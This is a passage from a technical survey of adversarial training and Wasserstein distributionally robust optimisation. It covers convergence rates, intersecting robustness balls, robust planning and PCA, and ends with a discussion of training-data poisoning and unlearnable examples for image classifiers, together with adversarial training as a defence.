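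Consistency over all measurable functions also doesn't guarantee consistency for a fixed network architecture. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent for the restricted classes of models it studies, which include linear models and one-layer networks. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives error bounds for a chosen class of models and proposes smooth adversarial losses that satisfy them. These bounds include extra terms that depend on the class and need not vanish, so they don't contradict the negative result.

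The ranking theorems support a firmer recommendation for comparing finished models or choosing when to stop training, which is to count errors under strong attacks instead of relying on the adversarial loss. The choice of loss also matters inside the attack. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Alexander Robey and co-workers that the network may correctly classify the point of highest cross-entropy within the budget even when it misclassifies another point there. If the two sets of probabilities above belonged to two points near the same image, an attack that maximised cross-entropy would choose the one with loss 1.20 and miss the error.

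## When does a ball around the training data contain the distribution that matters?

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss over a ball around the training set, but what usually matters is how the model does on new data. If the true distribution $P$ is close enough to the training set $P_n$ in $W_\infty$, a larger training radius covers the difference. Suppose some plan turns $P_n$ into $P$ without moving any mass farther than $\varepsilon_1$, and an attacker then moves each new input by at most $\varepsilon_2$. By the triangle inequality, no mass ends up farther than $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ from where it started. Every attacked version of the new data therefore lies in the ball of that radius around the training set, and

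$$R_{\varepsilon_2}(f;P)\le R_{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}(f;P_n)\quad\text{for every classifier } f.$$

This bound holds for all classifiers at once, including a network with millions of parameters that someone picked after looking at the data. Most generalisation bounds need a term that grows with the complexity of the model to cover such a choice. This one has no such term, but it requires $W_\infty(P_n,P)\le\varepsilon_1$, which is a hard condition for a sample to meet.

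### How quickly a sample approaches its source

The condition is easiest to meet for data on a line, where $W_\infty$ is the largest gap between matching percentiles. Liu, Liu and Lu (2018), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Empirical Measure in ∞-Wasserstein Distance*, take data between 0 and 1 whose density is at least λ everywhere, and prove that

$$\Pr\big(W_\infty(P_n,P)\ge t/\lambda\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

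If the density is uniform, the distance between the training data and the true distribution is below 0.136 with 95% probability for 100 examples and below 0.014 for 10,000. With 10,000 examples, training at a radius of 0.05 + 0.014 = 0.064 therefore covers attacks of size 0.05 on new data with the same probability. Convergence is slower if the density reaches zero. If it falls to zero linearly at some point, the bound shrinks only as the fourth root of $\log n/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

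In more dimensions, García Trillos and Slepčev prove that, with high probability,

$$W_\infty(P_n,P)\le C\times\begin{cases}(\ln n)^{3/4}/n^{1/2} & \text{if } d=2,\\ (\ln n/n)^{1/d} & \text{if } d\ge3,\end{cases}$$

and that these rates are the best possible. They assume that the data fill a bounded, connected region with a fairly regular boundary, and that the density stays between two positive constants. The theorem gives no value for $C$, which depends on the region and the density, so it tells us how fast the radius can shrink but not how large it should be.

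For $d\ge3$, the logarithm comes from gaps in the sample. The largest empty region has a volume of about $\ln n/n$, and the true distribution's mass in the middle of that region has to be moved from a training example at the edge. $W_1$ averages transport distances, so one unusually large gap hardly affects it.

The exponent $1/d$ is a much bigger problem than the logarithm. With 50,000 examples, $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.06 in three dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.72 in 26. Liu, Wang and colleagues give roughly 26 as the effective dimension of CIFAR-10. Halving 0.72 would take about 185 million times as many examples. The usual attack radius for these images is 8/255, or 0.03. Most new photographs differ from every training photograph by far more than that in at least one pixel, so a ball of this radius around the training set cannot contain the distribution they come from.

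### Separate clusters and class frequencies

If the data form separate clusters, $W_\infty$ doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited examples. Suppose half the true mass is spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1 and half over the interval from 10 to 11, and 53 of 100 examples fall on the left. The sample has 3% too much mass on the left, and that 3% has to cross a gap of length 9. So $W_\infty$ is at least 9, while $W_1$ is only about 0.3.

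The chance of an exact 50–50 split is 8% with 100 examples and 0.8% with 10,000, so a larger sample is more likely to leave $W_\infty$ at 9 or above. But the surplus typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which reduces the finite-$p$ distances. The table gives the lower bounds implied by the surplus alone.

| Distance | 53 of 100 on the left | 5,030 of 10,000 on the left |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.27 | 0.027 |
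| $W_2$ | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| $W_{10}$ | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| $W_\infty$ | 9 | 9 |

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses the same argument for any two separated groups. A surplus of order $1/\sqrt n$ has to cross a fixed gap, so $W_p$ is at least of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$. At $p=\infty$ the exponent is zero, so this lower bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. Consistent with this, Divol (2021) remarks in *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* that estimating a distribution is strictly harder without bounds on its density when $2p>d$, which is exactly when $n^{-1/(2p)}$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/d}$.

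When changing a label has infinite cost, the distance between $P_n$ and $P$ is infinite unless every class has exactly the same share in both. If 53% of the training examples are cats and the true share is 50%, no ball of finite radius around $P_n$ contains $P$.

Containment is sufficient but not necessary for good performance on new data. In the two-interval example, 97% of the mass can be matched within its own interval. The other 3% can add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate, however far it has to move. The same goes for a class whose frequency is off by 3 points. Containment fails in these cases because it requires all the mass to stay within the radius. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball explicitly allows a fraction of the mass, set by its parameter ρ, to move farther.

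### When the lowest risk jumps

The hard cap also makes the lowest achievable risk sensitive to tiny changes in the data. In Kim and Kwon's three-point example, that risk falls from two thirds to one third when one class moves away by an arbitrarily small distance. They show that a small change can cause a large drop but not a large rise. A sample can therefore make the classification problem look much easier than it is, as happened with the images of random noise.

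Kim and Kwon add that the best classifiers for the shifted data do not converge to the best classifier for the original data, which they say must guess evenly among the three classes at the origin. This added claim looks too strong, because always predicting the first class also has a risk of two thirds on the original data, so there is more than one best classifier. The objection does not affect the jump in the risk.

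Their remedy is to replace the cap with a smoother transport cost, such as $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$ for some $p>1$. Write $R^*(P)$ for the lowest risk that any classifier can reach when the attacker pays this cost. If the dual problem has a unique solution $g$, then

$$\sqrt n\,\Big(R^*(P_n)-\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(P_n)\big]\Big)\ \to\ N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[g_y(x)\big].$$

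Here $g_y(x)$ measures how much $R^*$ would change if there were slightly more data at $x$ with label $y$. The theorem shows that the lowest risk on a sample varies around its own average by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. It doesn't bound the distance between that average and $R^*(P)$, which is what we want to know.

A second limit theorem closes this gap by adding the same kind of random noise to the inputs in both the sample and the true distribution. The error is then also of order $1/\sqrt n$, but around the true value of the noisier problem. Kim and Kwon prove that $g$ is unique for two classes if each class has a density and occupies a connected region, unless the best attack pairs up all the mass of both classes.

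They also bound how much worse a classifier does on new data if it is the best possible one for the sample. Its excess risk, against an attacker who pays the smooth cost, is at most

$$2\max(2,L)\,W_1(P_n,P),$$

where $L$ depends on the cost. In this $W_1$, changing a label costs 1 instead of infinity, so a class frequency that is off by 3 points adds only 0.03 to the distance. If the data have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, nearly as fast in two, and like $n^{-1/d}$ from three dimensions on.

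Smoothing solves the problem with clusters and labels, but not the curse of dimensionality. For bounded data, a version of the result replaces $d$ with an effective dimension, which helps if the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface. The constant $L$ probably grows as the cost approaches a hard cap, since $(d/\varepsilon)^p$, where $d$ is now distance, has slope $p/\varepsilon$ at $d = \varepsilon$. The result concerns the best of *all* measurable classifiers, so it doesn't directly apply to a trained network.

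### A separate ball for sampling error

One can also keep the hard cap for the attacker and use a different distance for the sampling error. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) do this for linear classifiers in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. They argue against simply raising the radius of the $W_\infty$ ball because the ball leaves out label errors and because the radii needed for meaningful guarantees are typically too large.

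Their adversary first picks a distribution within $W_1$ distance $r$ of the training set, and then moves each input by up to ε. For a linear classifier with coefficients β, the second step only lowers the score by ε times a dual norm of β, so the attacked logistic loss $\ell_\varepsilon$ is still convex. The whole problem becomes

$$\min_{\beta,\ \lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*}\ \lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big\{\ell_\varepsilon(x_i,y_i),\ \ell_\varepsilon(x_i,-y_i)-\lambda\kappa\big\}.$$

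As before, λ is the penalty per unit of distance, and κ is the distance assigned to a label change. Under the condition on λ, moving the features any further never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the maximum is taken only over keeping or flipping the label. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.2, the attacked loss was 0.60. A $W_1$ radius of 0.01, also in the $\ell_2$ norm, raises it by 5 × 0.01 to 0.65 if κ is 1.

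A $W_1$ ball that reliably contains the true distribution can still be large, since its radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ features. Selvi and colleagues therefore add a second dataset, such as synthetic data or records from another region. If the true distribution is within $r$ of the training set and within $\hat r$ of the second dataset, it lies in the intersection of the two balls, which can be much smaller than either. The second radius must cover both sampling error and the real difference between the two sources. In practice, Selvi and colleagues choose both radii by cross-validation.

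Optimising over the intersection is NP-hard even if each dataset contains a single example. A conservative convex approximation can be solved instead, and it can ignore the second dataset when that dataset doesn't help.

In tests on ten standard datasets with $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.05, the intersection gave the lowest error every time, followed by the single $W_1$ ball and then by methods without a $W_1$ ball. The comparison between the single ball and plain adversarial training is the cleaner one, because both saw the same data. The synthetic data came from a generator fitted to three times as many real examples as the training set contained, so some of the gain from intersecting may simply come from more information. (One rival method did have the same synthetic data, and mixed it into its training set.)

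### Planning with sampled scenarios

$W_\infty$ sets have become popular in operations research for reasons mostly unrelated to attackers. The worst case separates by sample, so a planner can draw a small ball around each past observation and prepare for the worst point in each ball. *A data-driven approach to multi-stage stochastic linear optimization* (Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, 2018) applies this to decisions over several periods, where each observation is a whole path, such as a week of demand.

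In problems with several periods, the balls keep a plan from using early demand to identify which training path it is on. Suppose a shop has seen two-day demands of (10, 12) and (11, 7). A plan fitted to those paths alone can tell them apart by the first day's demand and order exactly the right amount for the second. With balls of radius 1, a first-day demand of 10.5 is compatible with both paths, so the plan has to hedge. Bertsimas and colleagues bound the gap between the optimal costs of the robust and true problems as the number of paths grows, and identify cases in which it vanishes. Their result allows any correlation between periods.

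In a two-stage problem, a planner makes one decision now and another after seeing the uncertain quantities. *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞-Wasserstein Distance* (Xie, 2019) shows that finding the worst case is NP-hard in general but easy under some conditions. One tractable case is when distance is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the uncertain quantities can take any real value, and their coefficients in the constraints all have the same sign. The same corner of each box-shaped ball is then the worst case for every constraint, so the problem reduces to an ordinary two-stage problem with a safety margin in the constraints and a penalty added to the cost.

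For example, suppose a shop can order stock at 1 per unit now or 2 per unit after seeing demand, and past demands were 8, 10 and 15. Without robustness, the best order is 10 units, with an average total cost of 13.33. With a radius of 1, the shop plans for demands of 9, 11 and 16, so it orders 11 units and expects to pay 14.33. If raising one uncertain quantity tightened some constraints and loosened others, no single corner would be worst, and the adversary would face a combinatorial choice. In that case, Xie's formula gives an upper bound that becomes exact as the radius goes to zero.

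*Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) groups the observations into clusters and draws a ball around each cluster's mean, which makes the problem smaller. One cluster gives classical robust optimisation, and one cluster per observation gives the $W_\infty$ ball. *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) treats problems in which a plan is judged by its worst element. It justifies using $W_\infty$ partly on the grounds that its statistical performance is similar to that of the finite-$p$ distances. This similarity holds up to a logarithmic factor for data with a bounded density on a connected region, but it fails in the two-interval example.

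### Principal components without containment

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by subtracting their mean and projecting them onto a lower-dimensional subspace. It chooses the subspace with the lowest reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between the centred data and their projections. Luo, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis*, minimise the worst reconstruction error over a $W_\infty$ ball and prove a guarantee for new data that doesn't require the ball to contain the distribution of those data.

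Like the variance, this error depends on the final mean, so the pointwise argument fails. If all the data sit at 0 on a line, for instance, moving them together leaves the variance at zero, while sending half to −ρ and half to ρ raises it to ρ². (In this subsection, ρ is the radius of the ball.) The adversary really does gain by splitting mass here. Luo and colleagues get round the problem by replacing the mean with a free centre $z$, since the variance is the smallest average squared distance to any centre. For a fixed centre the problem separates again, and the worst error for a given subspace is

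$$\min_z\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\|r_i\|+\rho\big)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the part of $x_i-z$ that the subspace fails to capture. Over a $W_2$ ball, the worst error is $(\sqrt{E}+\rho)^2$, where $E$ is the ordinary reconstruction error. That ranks all subspaces exactly as ordinary PCA does, so a $W_2$ adversary changes nothing.

The $W_\infty$ adversary can change the answer. One example uses the points (1, 1.5), (1, −1.5) and two copies of (−1, 0), with ρ = 1.

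| Direction kept | Sizes of the residuals | Ordinary error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Horizontal | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.125 | 3.625 |

Ordinary PCA keeps the vertical direction, while the robust version keeps the horizontal one. The robust error is the average of (residual + ρ)², which equals the ordinary error plus 2ρ times the average residual plus ρ². For the same ordinary error, the average residual is smaller when a few points account for most of that error.

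A true distribution with unbounded support, such as a Gaussian, lies outside every $W_\infty$ ball around a sample. Luo and colleagues assume only that the true distribution has a finite fourth moment. If the radius is at least some constant divided by $\sqrt n$, then with high probability the true reconstruction error is no larger than the worst error over the ball, for all subspaces at once. The sample may understate the true error by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the average-residual term in the worst error is large enough to make up for it.

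The rate is far better than $n^{-1/d}$, but the constant is very large. For ten independent standard normal features and a two-dimensional subspace, the formula gives a radius of about $217{,}000/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence. The true error is 8 for every subspace, and the worst error is always at least $\rho^2$. With fewer than about six billion examples, $\rho^2$ exceeds 8, so the guarantee is trivial. The result supports the idea that a ball can give valid bounds without containing the true distribution, but it isn't a practical way to choose the radius.

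### Poisoned training data

Sampling error has no hard limit on how far it moves mass. An attacker who alters the training data often does, because the changes must escape notice. If no training input moves farther than ε and the labels stay fixed, the bound from *Better Safe Than Sorry* described earlier applies. With $P$ for the clean training set and $\hat P$ for the poisoned one, it reads, for every classifier $f$,

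$$R_0(f;P)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\varepsilon}R_0(f;Q)\ =\ R_\varepsilon(f;\hat P).$$

The earlier Gaussian example has one strong feature of mean ±1 and a hundred weak ones of mean ±0.1. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, an attacker can flip the signs of the weak features' means or strengthen them to ±0.3. The table gives the error on clean data of the best linear classifier for each training distribution, assuming unlimited training data.

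| Training | Clean data | Weak features reversed | Weak features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 50% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 8.0% |

Ordinary training relies on the reversed features and does no better than guessing. Adversarial training gives no weight to any feature whose mean is within 0.2 of zero, so it uses only the strong feature. When the attacker strengthens the weak features, it still uses them but gives them less weight.

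*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao et al.) tests six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The figures are accuracy on clean test images.

| What the attacker adds to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Changes from a network trained to do harm | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
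| Changes that point to a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Changes that point to the right class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to the right class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training recovers nearly all the accuracy it would have had on clean data. The last attack adds the same random pattern to every image in a class, which takes a few seconds, while the network in the second row took about five days to train. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, so an ordinary network apparently learns the pattern and makes little use of the rest of the image.

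The defence lowers accuracy by over nine points if nobody has poisoned the data. The defender must also guess the attacker's budget. In a test with $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, the best training radius was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack, so a defender can often do well with a smaller radius than the theorem requires. A radius that was too small failed to stop the attacks, and one that was too large slightly reduced accuracy.

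The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Tao and colleagues also used images made of a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR photograph, where either half is enough to predict the label. Ordinary networks use only the digit, and their accuracy drops to about 49% when the digits are random. An earlier attempt at adversarial training, with a budget of 0.3 for every pixel, had not helped. Tao and colleagues instead trained against attacks that could change the digit in any way but could not change the photograph, and accuracy with random digits rose to about 90%.

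### Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

Some people poison their photographs to stop others from training on them without permission. Researchers call such data unlearnable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) defines the term to mean that a network trained on the data does very badly on clean test images but well on held-out poisoned ones. Whoever took the data may therefore not notice anything wrong. Adversarial training threatens this protection, so *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) aims to make poisons that survive it.

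An attack called EntF challenges the usual view, described in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), that a poison does little harm if the training radius is at least as large as the poison's budget. EntF pushes each training image away from the centre of its own class in a network's internal representation, or pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class, so that different classes share features. Against another attack, from *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the original data. The baseline seems to be ordinary training on clean data. If so, part of that gap is accuracy that adversarial training normally loses even without a poison.

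None of this contradicts the theorem, which bounds the clean risk by the adversarial risk on the poisoned data but doesn't guarantee that the adversarial risk is small. Suppose one class is at 0 and the other at 1, and the attacker and defender each have a budget of 0.3. The attacker moves the classes to 0.3 and 0.7. During training, the defender's own perturbations can then bring both classes to 0.5, so no classifier has an adversarial risk below 50%. A boundary at 0.5, which is perfect on the clean data, has an adversarial risk of 100% on the poisoned data. Always predicting the same class has an adversarial risk of 50%, so adversarial training favors it over that boundary, even though it gets half the clean data wrong.

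For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this can't be the whole explanation. Pydi and Jog's bound is zero up to a radius of 40/255, so training images of cats and dogs are more than 80/255 apart, and the poison can bring them at most 16/255 closer. That leaves them too far apart for the defender's perturbations to make them meet, so some classifier separates the poisoned images robustly and also classifies every clean training image correctly. The later attacks must therefore depend on what networks learn easily, or on how well they generalise from the training images to new ones, and the theorem covers neither.
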